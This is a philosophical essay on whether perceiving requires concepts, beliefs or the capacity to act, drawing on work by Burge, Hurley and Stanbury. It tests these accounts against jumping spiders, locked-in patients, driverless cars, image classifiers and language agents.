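The figure refutes the idea that perceiving is believing, but it is compatible with a weaker version of the first premise. The psychologist's visual state inaccurately presents the equal lines as unequal. In this weaker sense, she takes the lines to be unequal without accepting that they are. McDowell can agree with this, so the disagreement is now about whether a state can present things as being some way without concepts.

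### Infants, animals and two meanings of "concept"

Evans objected that Armstrong's explanation of perception in terms of belief "gets things the wrong way round", because belief is a more sophisticated state than perception, connected with judgement and reasons. Newborn babies, dogs and bats seem to perceive, but it is much less clear that they judge. Sanhueza Rodríguez defends Armstrong by showing that he required little for having a concept. Armstrong would have ascribed colour concepts to a baby that responded systematically to blocks of different colours, even if it could not speak.

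The argument for the conclusion about systems without beliefs is persuasive only if "concept" has a modest meaning in one premise and a demanding meaning in the next. If the baby with the blocks has colour concepts, then perceiving plausibly requires concepts, but having concepts no longer requires inferences. If concepts are what Brandom says they are, then having them does require inferences, but we need a separate reason to think that the baby must have them to see a block as red.

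Burge thinks no such reason exists. He accuses several leading philosophers of the last century of over-intellectualising perception. On his reading, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, P. F. Strawson required general principles for counting a body as the same one over time; W. V. Quine required the use of plurals, pronouns, negation and quantifiers such as "all" and "some"; and Davidson required beliefs about beliefs. A jumping spider has none of these, yet it can pick out its prey and leap on it. The reviewer finds Burge's case against the whole tradition devastating but complains that he often reads its members uncharitably.

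Burge and the philosopher Ned Block also argue that perception lacks the logical structure of thought. In an ancient story, the dog of the philosopher Chrysippus chases its quarry to a fork in the road, sniffs one branch, finds no scent and runs down the other without sniffing. If the story were true, a good explanation would be that the dog reasoned "this way or that way; not this way; so that way". Nothing in perception seems to need "or" or "not" to explain it. The Necker cube, for example, is a line drawing in which either of two square faces could be the nearer one. As Nes and colleagues report, Block points out that people see one face in front and then the other, rather than seeing the cube as having "either this face or that face" in front.

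Perception may also lack the flexibility of thought. Evans held that thinkers can recombine their concepts, so anyone who can think that the brick is above the ball can also think that the ball is above the brick. Nes and colleagues cite Johnson's observation that he could see a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not a large glass sphere inside a small black box. The second arrangement is impossible, but it is easy to think about. However, Johnson doubted that thought is fully recombinable either, so the example may not show a difference in kind between perception and thought.

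### Conceptualist replies

Some defenders of the view that perception involves concepts look for evidence in fast visual processing. Nes and colleagues describe an argument by Eric Mandelbaum, based on experiments in which people watched a sequence of pictures shown for 13 milliseconds each. The viewers did better than chance at telling whether one of the pictures had shown, say, a car. Mandelbaum thinks thought is too slow to have influenced this, and concludes that vision itself sorts things under concepts such as *car* and *dog*. His argument supports the claim that perception involves concepts, but not the claim that concepts require inferences. An image classifier also sorts pictures quickly, and Brandom would say that it has no more grasp of *car* than the parrot has of *red*.

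Breed (2020), in *Perception and Inference*, gives a more careful reply to Burge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that creatures without reason have perceptual states that represent their surroundings without depending on concepts. But Burge himself says that a perceptual state must belong to the whole individual, not just to one of its subsystems, and must help explain how things are from the individual's point of view. In a rational creature, that point of view includes beliefs. Breed concludes that a rational creature's perceptual states must be rationally related to its beliefs and able to serve as reasons for them.

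He compares this with Millikan's theory, in which the content of the frog's visual signal depends on the system that uses the signal. He argues that if the user of a perceptual state is a whole person who reasons, the visual system's contribution matters only so far as the person can recognise it. Unlike Brandom, he holds that perception itself can entitle someone to a claim. A person who opens her eyes and sees frost is entitled to say that there is frost, without having done anything to earn that entitlement.

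A critic could point to a woman who steps over a kerb while absorbed in an argument on the phone. Her vision guides her foot, though she forms no belief about the kerb and draws no inference. Breed requires only that a perceptual state be *able* to serve as a reason, and perhaps hers was, since she would have had an answer if asked why she raised her foot. His conclusion is more defensible than the original argument's because it is conditional. If a system has beliefs, its perceptions must be able to support them. This implies nothing about systems without beliefs, such as a spider or a robot vacuum cleaner. Susan Hurley holds that animals can act for reasons without having fully general concepts, which also weakens the claim that a system must be either fully rational or merely responsive.

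Burge's view still faces a difficulty. He allows vision to represent shape, colour, motion, texture and perhaps a few kinds of thing, such as food. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* takes this to imply that people don't strictly see baseball bats or CD players, but see shapes and colours and form beliefs about the rest. The reviewer prefers to say that people learn to perceive new kinds of thing, with perception and concepts working closely together. That could be true of adult humans even if babies perceive with no help from concepts. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, argues that percepts are metaphysically independent of concepts.

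### Why perception should not depend too much on belief

The Müller-Lyer lines have also persuaded some philosophers that perception must be partly independent of belief. Fodor explained the illusion by saying that vision is encapsulated, which means that it draws on sensory stimulation and a limited store of its own information, but not on most of what the person knows. The viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal therefore never reaches the system that estimates their length. In thought, by contrast, almost any belief can bear on any other. Something a person learns about astronomy might change her view of evolution.

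Encapsulation is useful because people who saw only what they already believed could never correct their beliefs by looking. The psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn (1999) defended a limited version of it, in which beliefs cannot affect the early stage of vision. Beliefs can still direct attention and influence what a person concludes from what early vision produces.

Several experiments seem to count against even this. Nes and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Hansen and colleagues suggesting that an object looks yellower to people who believe it is a banana. Firestone and Scholl (2016) replied that such experiments have methodological flaws. Other evidence shows that practice changes what people see, as when someone learns to spot pine trees at a glance. Defenders of encapsulation can accept this, because slow learning may alter the visual system's own store of information without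 giving it access to the person's current beliefs. Attention is harder to reconcile with encapsulation, because it depends on what people want and know, and it can change how large an object or how strong a contrast appears.

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, agrees that thought affects perception but denies that this removes the border between them. He holds that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, and that thought isn't. In an iconic representation, relations between the representations mirror relations between the things represented. On a map, for example, dots that are farther apart stand for stations that are farther apart. Neurons that fire faster for louder sounds would likewise represent loudness iconically. The numerals "49.9" and "50" don't, because they look quite different but stand for nearly the same loudness. *On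 Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* disputes this way of drawing the border, arguing that large parts of thought also depend on iconic representations.

In 2018, the philosopher Jacob Beck instead proposed that perception is stimulus-dependent in a way that thought is not, because stimulation of the senses causally sustains perception. His *Between Perception and Thought* gives the example of seeing the red lines on a COVID test and judging that you have COVID. If you close your eyes, you stop seeing the lines, but the judgement remains.

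Hallucinations are a problem for this proposal because they can seem perceptual although no object sustains them. According to Nes and colleagues, Beck replies that a hallucination comes from a mechanism whose *function* is to produce stimulus-dependent states. Another problem is that some thoughts also depend on a stimulus. A person who looks at a dog and thinks "that one bit my brother" needs the dog in view to pick it out as "that one". Beck answers that only the "that one" in this thought has the function of depending on the stimulus, whereas in perceiving a brown dog, the attribution of brownness has this function too.

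Beck's test separates perception from thought, but it wasn't designed to separate perception from registration. The bend in a thermostat's strip depends completely on the stimulus, yet the thermostat only registers temperature, so depending on the stimulus is at most a necessary condition for perceiving.

### When expectation replaces the input

Every perceiver makes some use of expectations. *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief* (Helton and Nanay, 2023) discusses amodal completion, the representation of parts of an object that the senses carry no information about. Someone who sees a cat behind a picket fence sees one cat rather than separate strips, and how she fills in the hidden parts depends on the cats she has encountered before. People fill in the unseen far side of a coffee cup in the same way. Helton and Nanay conclude that background beliefs often contribute to perception,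 and that there is no clear distinction between perceptual beliefs and others.

If expectations are so common, we need to know when they replace perception. A night watchman, for example, is supposed to check a gate on a monitor every hour. The gate is always shut, so he stops looking and writes "gate shut" each time. His entries are true, and he can give reasons for them. He can also infer from them that the guard dogs are still inside, and plan his rounds accordingly. He has every inferential link that Brandom could require, but he isn't perceiving the gate, and he would still write "gate shut" if it swung open.

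A standard formula for combining an expectation with a sensor reading shows how one shades into the other. If the errors in each are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimate = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × expectation

where *w* = *σₑ*² / (*σₑ*² + *σᵣ*²), and *σₑ* and *σᵣ* are the typical errors in the expectation and the reading. Suppose a driverless car expects a cyclist to be 20 m ahead, give or take 2 m, and its lidar gives 26 m, give or take 1 m. Then *w* is 4/5, and the car puts the cyclist at 24.8 m. If its software wrongly treats the expectation as accurate to within 0.1 m, *w* falls to about 0.01 and the estimate is 20.06 m. The car has a sensor in working order and almost ignores it.

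The weight *w* is also the number of metres the estimate moves when the reading changes by one metre and the expectation stays fixed. At *w* = 0 the estimate doesn't depend on the current stimulus, like the watchman's entries. The car then isn't perceiving where the cyclist is, however richly the estimate connects with its plans. The formula doesn't give a value of *w* at which perceiving begins, and there may not be one. But it explains why the cat behind the fence differs from the case where *w* = 0. When the cat walks on, the visible strips change and the filled-in parts move with them.

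This conclusion follows from stimulus-dependence, and encapsulation alone wouldn't establish it. A visual system could be unaffected by any of the person's beliefs and still fail to respond to input from the eyes because its own stored assumptions were too strong. Beliefs could also influence what a system sees while it remains highly sensitive to light. For machines, then, the important question is how much the input still matters after expectations have had their effect.

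If the cyclist passes behind a parked lorry, the car's software may keep moving her estimated position forward at her last known speed, without any new readings of her. For those few seconds the car predicts where she is but doesn't perceive her. We would say the same of a person watching from the pavement, or of a jumping spider that loses sight of its prey during a detour, until the prey comes back into view.

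### A language model and an image classifier

A language model that takes only text has learned a huge number of the transitions between sentences that Brandom's parrot lacks. It will usually continue "The ball is scarlet, so it is" with "red", and it can say why a ball that is red all over isn't green all over. Brandom describes mastery of a concept as a practical ability to tell what follows from what, and the model displays this ability at least in part. Brandom could still deny that the model makes claims, because making a claim means undertaking a commitment. A model may defend a statement under questioning and assert the opposite in the next conversation, and it is unclear whether anything in it counts as a commitment to either.

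Even if the model has concepts, it doesn't follow that it perceives. People who have been blind from birth can reason well about colours they have never seen. In Brandom's terms, the model makes inferences without responding to the world. It does respond to the words in its prompt, and these might count as sensory input, but that would at most make text the thing it perceives, just as a person who reads a letter about a fire sees the letter and not the fire.

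The classifier, by contrast, meets the demand for stimulus-dependence because its output depends on the picture, but its inferential links are missing or wrong. Suppose its labels include "scarlet" and "red". Scarlet things are red, so the probability of "red" should never be lower than the probability of "scarlet". But the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, as if the labels were mutually exclusive, so if it gives "scarlet" 0.7, it can give "red" no more than 0.3. Scoring each label separately and requiring "red" to score at least as high as "scarlet" would make the scores consistent, but they would still not serve as premises in any inference.

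A philosopher who accepts the demanding argument would conclude that neither system perceives. On Burge's account, the classifier's lack of constancies counts against it, as does the absence of a whole individual that could have its states, but its lack of inferences does not.

Joining the two systems would not necessarily produce a perceiver. An engineer could send the classifier's label to the language model as a word, so that the model receives "red" whenever a red ball is in front of the camera and reasons from that. The model would then be like a person in a closed room who learns the colours of things from a friend on the telephone. Her beliefs vary reliably with the colours and she can draw conclusions from them, but she doesn't see anything red. A vision-language model has a more direct connection, because its language component receives vectors computed from the picture instead of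 a word chosen by a classifier. It can use the same vectors to answer unanticipated questions about the ball's colour, shape and position. This gives it a better claim to perceive the ball than the woman on the telephone has, provided that the vectors control its answers when the picture conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give.

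## Intention, action and degrees of rationality

The sight of prey can make a jumping spider leap, wait, or walk away to find a better route, depending on the circumstances. Some philosophers think that this flexibility separates perceiving from registering. In their view, a sensory state is a perception only if the creature can use it in more than one way to pursue its goals. They don't require the creature to have concepts that it can apply to any subject, or to be able to justify its beliefs. On this view, the spider could perceive its prey even though it cannot explain why it turned left and probably can't draw general conclusions from what it sees.

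### Perceiving as part of acting

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Consciousness in Action* (1998) that perception and agency depend on each other. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a reconstruction of her argument, she made this claim at two levels. At the subpersonal level of nerve signals and other mechanisms, she held that inputs and outputs affect each other. At the personal level of what someone sees, intends and does, she made the stronger claim that nothing could be a perceiver without being an agent, or an agent without being a perceiver.

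Some of her evidence for the first claim comes from cases in which experience changes although the sensory input stays the same. If a person's eye muscles are paralysed and she tries to look 10 degrees to the right, the image on her retina doesn't move, but the world seems to. One explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of its command to the eye. If the eye had turned 10 degrees to the right, the image of a stationary room would have shifted 10 degrees to the left. No shift occurred, so the brain treats the room as having moved 10 degrees to the right. Other evidence comes from cases in which the input changes but the experience doesn't, as when people who wear goggles that distort their view report, after adapting, that things look much as they did before.

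A fruit fly performs a similar computation when it turns, which Burge says involves no representation. So the mechanism alone is poor evidence of perception. Hurley also warned against inferring facts about persons directly from facts about their mechanisms.

That argument starts from the fact that a conscious perceiver's experiences belong to a single point of view. Kant suggested that they belong together because the person can think about each of them. Hurley thought this demanded too much of animals, and that one version of it led to a regress. Suppose one state represents a thing as red and another represents it as a pencil. If we try to unite them by adding a third state that represents them as belonging together, we then have three states to unite. Adding an intention to unite them creates the same problem.

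Hurley's own answer, which she summarises in *Making sense of animals*, is that a perceiver keeps track of how its perceptions depend on its actions. Someone who turns her head to the right expects a stationary lamp to shift left in her view. If the lamp stays in the same part of her view, she sees it as moving. Hurley thought that the distinction between oneself and the world comes mainly from how things resist one's attempts to control them.

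This is a good account of what a perspective without concepts could be, but a less convincing proof that every perceiver must be an agent. The examples show that human experience depends on commands to the muscles, but they leave open whether another kind of creature could see without sending any. The argument from unity is about conscious perception, so someone who thinks that perception can be unconscious could accept it and still allow for unconscious perceivers that never act.

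### Islands of practical rationality

If perceivers must be agents, then which systems can perceive depends partly on how rational an agent has to be. Hurley thought philosophers set the standard too high because they take reasons for belief as their model. A reason for belief seems to require a premise, a conclusion and concepts the thinker can use elsewhere, but a reason for action may be useful in only one kind of situation. Hurley said that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons they cannot carry over to other contexts.

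Experiments with rats show that rationality can be uneven even within one animal. Rats can learn both to approach the place where food usually arrives and to press a lever for food. Hurley describes what happens when experimenters change the consequences of these actions or make the food less attractive.

| | Approaching the place where food arrives | Pressing a lever for food |
|---|---|---|
| The action stops bringing food | The rats keep approaching | The rats press less |
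| The rats come to associate the food with nausea | They approach less at once | They press less only after meeting the food again |

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1993 that an intentional action must respond both to what the animal wants and to what the animal has learned about how to get it. By that standard, pressing the lever is intentional and approaching the food is not. Yet the approach responds faster to the change in what the rat wants, so neither behaviour is more flexible in every respect.

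Hurley's more striking example is Sarah Boysen's chimpanzee Sheba. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and she got those in the other. She kept pointing to the larger pile and so got the smaller one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller numeral well above chance, but went back to pointing to the larger pile when the sweets returned.

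Sheba may always have understood the rule and just been unable to stop herself pointing at a big pile of sweets. Hurley doubts this because of a later experiment in which one dish held sweets and the other a numeral. Resisting sweets in favour of a numeral ought to be especially hard, but three of the five chimpanzees did as well with the mixed pairs as with two numerals. Of the others, one favoured sweets and one numerals. Five animals are too few to settle the matter, and Hurley says she needs only the possibility that an animal's reasons are bound to a context in this way.

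People also have islands of rationality. Peter Wason gave people four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule "If a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The right answer is D and 7, since only a card with D on one side and something other than 3 on the other would break the rule. Between 90% and 95% of people get it wrong, including people with training in logic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley argues that a person who catches a cheat this way acts for a reason of her own, even if she can't apply the same reasoning to letters and numbers. People differ from Sheba in that their language is evidence of general abilities that they sometimes fail to use.

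### Holism and the possibility of mistake

Hurley sets two conditions for saying that a reason is the animal's own and not merely an explanation that observers find convenient. She calls the first holism. What an animal does must depend on its perceptions and its intentions together:

action = *f*(perception, intention)

A fixed reflex depends on the stimulus alone. With holism, an animal's action depends on both what it sees and what it wants. This is a much coarser ability than being able to recombine any concept with any other.

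A thermostat with a dial meets this condition in a simple way. At 18 degrees it turns the heating on if the dial is set to 20, and leaves it off if the dial is set to 16. Hurley accepts this, and relies on her other condition, the possibility of mistake, to exclude the thermostat. That condition requires a difference between doing the wrong thing for one goal and doing the right thing for another. A thermostat's dispositions don't determine whether it is failing to keep the room moderate or succeeding in making it extreme.

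Hurley thinks that a creature can meet the condition if it has a more complex control system and a history that gives the system a function. Control can be made more complex by adding a forward model, which predicts the results of a movement before sensory feedback arrives. A forward model can predict wrongly, but Hurley regards that as a local fault, which the system can correct without the animal as a whole having made a mistake. To explain how the animal itself can make a mistake, she also appeals to evolution or culture to determine what it is supposed to do. An agent's reasons are therefore partly constituted by things outside it.

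Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument that this is enough, but she points out that concepts wouldn't help. A woman might reason that if Ann outranks Beth and Beth outranks Cath, then Ann outranks Cath, but fail to reason the same way about the sizes of trees. She may have made a mistake about trees, or she may have correctly followed a different rule that applies only to social rank. Saying that she has the concept "greater than" doesn't settle which, because we can ask the same question about the concept. This is a version of a puzzle about following rules that Saul Kripke made famous, and it arises for everybody.

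I think this reply succeeds against a critic who holds that only creatures with concepts can make mistakes. But it makes Hurley's account easier for machines to satisfy than she may have intended. Engineers commonly give robots forward models, and on some theories training can give a network functions. Her account requires control that is "relatively complex and flexible", and it gives no reason why a driverless car couldn't have such control.

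### Whether folk psychology is the right tool

Two commentaries from 2003 question this framework. Hurley describes animals in the terms of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want, intend and believe. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that there are many possibilities between a creature of habit and a full intentional agent, but he doubts that folk psychology is a good way to describe them. If people use it mainly to make sense of one another, act together and assign responsibility, it doesn't serve those purposes with animals. And if it doesn't accurately describe the mechanisms of human minds, we shouldn't expect it to describe those of spiders.

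In his commentary *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), Peter Godfrey-Smith observes that Hurley's discussion has a complicated relationship to an unresolved debate about what folk psychology is for. Philosophers disagree about how far its categories are meant to pick out parts of the mind's causal organisation. If they are, saying that Sheba intended to get more sweets is a claim about what goes on inside her; otherwise, it may be about patterns in her behaviour.

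Hurley replies that people have always worked with animals, and that many have dealt more with their animals than with people from distant cultures. People also want to understand those they will never meet, such as people who lived centuries ago, so their interest in interpretation isn't purely practical. She denies that a true description of an animal's reasons must match the layout of its brain. She says rationality would not be threatened even if brains turned out to be reliable but as hard to interpret as a bowl of spaghetti.

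Sterelny's objection about purposes is weaker for machines, since a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car has to anticipate what it will do. His objection about mechanisms is more serious. Suppose an engineer lists 100 possible sensor readings and 10 possible goals, and writes down a movement for each of the 1,000 combinations. A robot that looks up its movements in this table would act on its readings and goals together, so it would show holism. Hurley calls worries about look-up tables overwrought and biologically irrelevant. No animal could work this way, but a simple machine could, so we would want to know how a machine produces its behaviour before calling that behaviour rational.

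### How much action perceiving needs

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that seeing is a skill, the mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. They illustrated this with a missile that follows an aeroplane by camera. When the missile speeds up, the image of the aeroplane grows, and when the missile turns, the image slides sideways. A guidance system tuned to these regularities has mastered them in a limited sense. But O'Regan and Noë thought that to be visually aware of something, a perceiver must also use the skill in planning, reasoning and the like.

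The missile has a sort of constancy, locates things relative to itself and acts on what it senses, but it has only one goal and one means of achieving it. If we think it only registers the aeroplane, we need a further condition for perception, and integration with other goals and actions is an obvious candidate.

Nanay's *Between Perception and Action* (2013) sets a lower standard for the connection between perceiving and acting. On his account, to pick up a cup you must represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open your hand far enough, and its weight to lift it with the right force. He calls these properties action-properties, and the perceptual states that attribute them pragmatic representations. These representations can be incorrect, and then they guide the movement badly. They don't need the structure of a sentence, and they are typically unconscious. Nanay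 thinks that they, rather than beliefs and desires, explain most of what people and animals do.

Nanay's account gives a clear idea of what a robot arm would have to represent. But he doesn't define perception by its role in action, since he thinks some perceptual states guide no action. Someone admiring the view from a bench may have no urge to do anything. Hurley could reply that this person is still *able* to act on what she sees, for example by getting up when a storm approaches. So we should test whether a perceptual state is available for action, even if the perceiver doesn't use it.

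In "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2019), Cameron Buckner asks how little an animal needs in order to count as inferring something. He suggests that an animal without language can infer what to do by judging how similar its situation is to others it has learned about. If he is right, Hurley's islands differ less from ordinary reasoning than they seem to. It is also harder to deny that trained networks reason, because they are good at responding to similarities. Anyone who claims that a network reasons would still have to show that a judgement of similarity gave it a reason to act, and didn't merely trigger a response.

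### The captain and the wind

A state available for action might be available only to some part of a system. A person's pupils widen in a dim room, but she doesn't widen them, and we wouldn't say that she perceived how dim the room was just because her pupils widened. Whole-agent attribution means crediting a state to the person, animal or machine as a whole and not just to one of its subsystems. Burge requires this for perception, and he thinks that a sensory state belongs to the individual if it can initiate action by the individual.

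Stanbury's (2020) master's thesis, *Do we have Unconscious Perception?*, argues that a perceptual state can guide action without belonging to the whole agent, because there are two kinds of guidance. He borrows an example from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which we attribute a ship's course to the captain while he steers towards a harbour, but not if the rudder breaks and the wind takes over. Similarly, we attribute movements to a person when she controls them, and to her mechanisms when they bypass her. Stanbury concludes that a perceptual state belongs to the whole agent if and only if its content is available for "intentional coordination", the kind of control someone has while making coffee, when she can add more milk, let the cup cool or give it to someone else.

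He offers five indicators of this control:

- **Integration:** the content combines with memory and with the rest of what the agent knows.
- **Flexible behaviour:** the agent can use the content in whatever way the situation calls for.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** the agent acts because it expects the action to bring about a result it is after.
- **Power of veto:** the content doesn't bypass the agent, which can hold back a movement it was about to make.
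- **Self-prompting:** the agent uses the content on its own initiative, without someone telling it to.

Stanbury calls the list a starting point. An agent can meet each indicator to different degrees, and the more indicators it meets, the stronger the case that it perceives. Some cases will be unclear. He drew up the list to argue that people who respond to things they deny seeing, as in blindsight, may not be perceiving them, but he also applies it to spiders and cars.

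The distinction between the two kinds of guidance makes sense for machines. In a simple anti-lock braking system, sensors detect when a wheel is about to lock, and the system eases the brake on that wheel. Nothing else in the car uses the signal, which makes it like the one that widens the pupils. A driverless car's estimate of where a cyclist is can affect its speed, its position in the lane and its choice of route. This estimate is much more widely available than the braking signal, but whether anything in the car corresponds to the captain is a separate question.

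### Spiders on a detour

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of jumping spider that hunt other spiders. Each trial began with a spider on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far to reach by leaping, and the tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. It couldn't see the prey after it left the tower, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway to get to the right one. In all 15 species, spiders chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

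Stanbury says that the spiders meet all five indicators. They keep the prey's location in mind while they travel and vary their route to suit the obstacles. He adds observations of *Portia*, a genus that hunts spiders in their webs. In the wild, a *Portia* may walk away from a web, climb through vegetation for more than an hour, and then lower itself on a thread until it is level with its victim and can swing in to attack. Stanbury considers *Portia* self-prompting because it can wait for minutes or hours and then move when it judges the time is right.

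The experiment is strong evidence of integration and goal-directed behaviour. A spider that only turned towards visible prey would have had nothing to turn towards once it climbed down. The evidence for a power of veto is weaker. Passing the wrong walkway involves a veto only if the spider had some tendency to take it, and choosing correctly doesn't show that it did. Waiting is also weak evidence of self-prompting, since an oven timer waits too. A better test would be whether the spider adjusts how long it waits when circumstances change, for example when its victim turns round or the wind shakes the web.

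Cross and Jackson propose that the results show genuine cognition based on representation. Their claim is mostly about what the spider remembers on its way, but it also supports a claim about perception. The spider could see which box held the prey only from the top of the tower, so its memory must have come from what it saw there. What it saw could then guide a later choice in a different place. Hunting may be the spider's only island of rationality, but Hurley's account requires only one.

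### Do driverless cars perceive?

Stanbury next considers Waymo's driverless cars. He imagines a man who runs through a busy city, stopping at red lights and dodging traffic, and who meets all five indicators. He argues that if it is uncontroversial that this man perceives, it should be uncontroversial that the cars do too. They combine laser, radar and camera readings with a stored map, and slow down, swerve or brake hard as the situation requires. At a junction where other drivers refuse to give way, a car may edge forward to show that it intends to go. It can also abandon its current course when someone runs into the road. Stanbury thinks the cars are almost certainly not conscious, but that this doesn't affect whether they perceive.

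Stanbury's information about the sensors and the car that edges forward comes from a 2011 article, published several years before the project took the name Waymo. In a common design, the car still maps its surroundings and plans a path through them. The indicators are harder to check in newer cars that rely mostly on one trained network, because there may be no separate list of objects or separate plan for an engineer to inspect. Companies that run driverless taxis also employ people who can advise a car remotely when it meets something it can't interpret. Stanbury's description of the cars as "hands-off" after their initial programming is therefore no longer quite right, and may never have been.

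The car does best on integration and flexibility. It is less clear whether it has the power of veto. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, one part of its software may override another, but a kettle's safety switch also overrides the heating element when the kettle boils dry. Veto in Stanbury's sense requires the agent itself to do the overriding, so it assumes we can already tell the agent from its parts. The veto indicator would support the car's case better if the braking came from the same planner that chooses its routes and weighs late arrival against risk.

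Stanbury himself finds self-prompting the hardest indicator to judge. He decides that the programmers gave the car the ability to prompt itself, because it can switch routes when the road ahead is blocked. A critic will say that the car would never have set out if a passenger hadn't ordered a ride. Left in a car park without orders, it will do only what the company has arranged for cars without passengers, such as driving off to recharge.

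This objection conflates being given a goal with needing to be prompted to notice something. Stanbury's argument about blindsight needs the second kind of prompting, since experimenters have to persuade people with blindsight to guess about things they say they can't see. Nobody has to tell the car that a child has stepped off the kerb. Human taxi drivers also go where passengers tell them to, and this doesn't cast doubt on their eyesight, so the fact that someone else chooses the car's destination isn't a good reason to deny that it perceives the road. But responding without being prompted doesn't show much either, since a smoke alarm does the same.

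The source of the car's goals still matters for a different reason. A taxi driver can also use what she sees to help someone who has fallen over, buy a sandwich or decide to go home. The vision scientists Goodale and Milner describe a partly automatic rover on Mars. Its operator on Earth picks out a rock, and the rover works out its own movements to reach it. The operator wants to know about the rock, while the rover's sensors only serve to get it there. If we count the operator and the rover as one system, the goal belongs to that larger system, and perhaps the perceiving does too. A driverless car and its passenger could be a similar pair.

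I'm not fully convinced that the passenger and the car form a single perceiver. If the car avoids a swerving cyclist while the passenger is asleep, the passenger hasn't perceived her, and treating the two as one perceiver doesn't explain how the car avoided her. It is better to ask how many goals the car's information serves. It serves getting to the destination, staying in the lane, keeping a safe distance and not hitting anyone, and the planner has to trade these off. This integration is limited to driving, but it is fairly broad within that domain. If integration is the right criterion, the car perceives to some extent. It wouldn't follow that the car *wants* to avoid the cyclist in the way that a driver does, because failing to avoid her isn't bad for the car unless it has interests.

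### What language agents want

Some machines have what look like explicit goals. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the inhabitant's observations in a file as ordinary sentences. It prompts the language model to select the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them and plan what to do next, and it adds the plan to the file.

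One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the village inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do there, and it used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of belief and desire, this agent has both. Besides representationalism, which ties beliefs and desires to what is inside the believer's head, they discuss theories that place few demands on an agent's internal structure:

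- Narrow dispositionalism holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent was disposed to do what would make the party succeed, given what it had on file.
- Interpretationism, which includes Dennett's view, credits a thing with beliefs and desires if they make sense of its behaviour. Without the party, nothing would unify the agent's many conversations.
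- Wide dispositionalism adds that belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel holds a view of this kind. If the agent isn't conscious, it could be only a borderline believer.

They reject wide dispositionalism as a reason for doubt, because they think we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether the aliens were conscious. They also consider the worry that interpretationism implies that thermometers have beliefs. An interpretationist like Dennett can answer that we should attribute beliefs to a thing only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. This answer works better for Smallville than for Dennett's thermostat, which becomes easier to interpret as a believer only as he adds to it.

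Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion is conditional on the theories, and narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism set very weak requirements. They accept that on some versions of these theories even a simple system trained with rewards would have beliefs. Somebody who thinks this is absurd will take it as evidence against the theories. The important fact about a sentence in the file that begins "You desire that" is that it functions as a desire. If you replaced the party in the file with a fishing trip, you would expect the agent to start asking its neighbours about fishing. It would be a mistake to rely on the words "You desire that", since an engineer could also put them above a shopping list.

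Even if the agent has beliefs and desires, it doesn't perceive the village. Smallville's software sends it sentences about what is nearby, much as someone might learn the colour of a ball by telephone. The agent has many uses for this information but no senses. The missile is closely connected to what it senses but can do almost nothing with the information. A robot that planned with a language model and saw through a camera could have both the connection and the uses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention PaLM-E, a Google system that uses a multimodal language model to control a mobile robot. Experiments could test whether such a robot's plans really depend on what its camera shows.

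An image classifier does poorly by this standard because it has one kind of output and treats a picture the same way whatever anybody wants to know. A vision-language model's response to a picture depends on the question, which looks like Hurley's holism with the question in place of the intention. But the question comes from the user, and in the simplest case the model does nothing until the user asks it.

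### Perceivers that cannot act

The strongest apparent counterexample to any claim that perception requires action is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. She may be unable to reach for the cup in front of her, but no one would deny that she sees it. Stanbury answers that what she sees is still available to her and only the path from her brain to her limbs is blocked. He compares her to a fragile glass wrapped in padding, which doesn't shatter when dropped but is as fragile as before.

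Many locked-in patients can also move their eyes on purpose. For people who can't even do that, Stanbury turns to mental actions. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a 23-year-old woman who was apparently in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. Scans showed activity in the same brain areas as in 34 healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. Stanbury thinks she was probably perceiving the instructions, because she used what she heard to direct what she imagined. He acknowledges that other philosophers doubt whether the scans show an intentional act.

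His reply to the counterexample succeeds, but it changes the requirement. If imagining tennis counts as acting, then perceiving requires no connection to movement. What one senses must instead be available to something that has goals and can choose among ways of pursuing them, even if all of those ways are mental.

A camera system with no outputs differs from the patient, even though it has the constancies that Burge asks for, or something close to them. Its software keeps an updated list of the people and cars in the picture and their estimated positions, but nothing reads the list. Stanbury's test is to consider what would happen if the padding were removed. The patient could pick up the cup if doctors could restore her connection to her limbs, but connecting the camera system to wheels wouldn't make them turn, because nothing in the system determines where to go. An engineer would have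 to add a planner and goals, which means building a new device rather than removing padding from the old one. A driverless car with its wheels removed and its planner still running is more like the patient.

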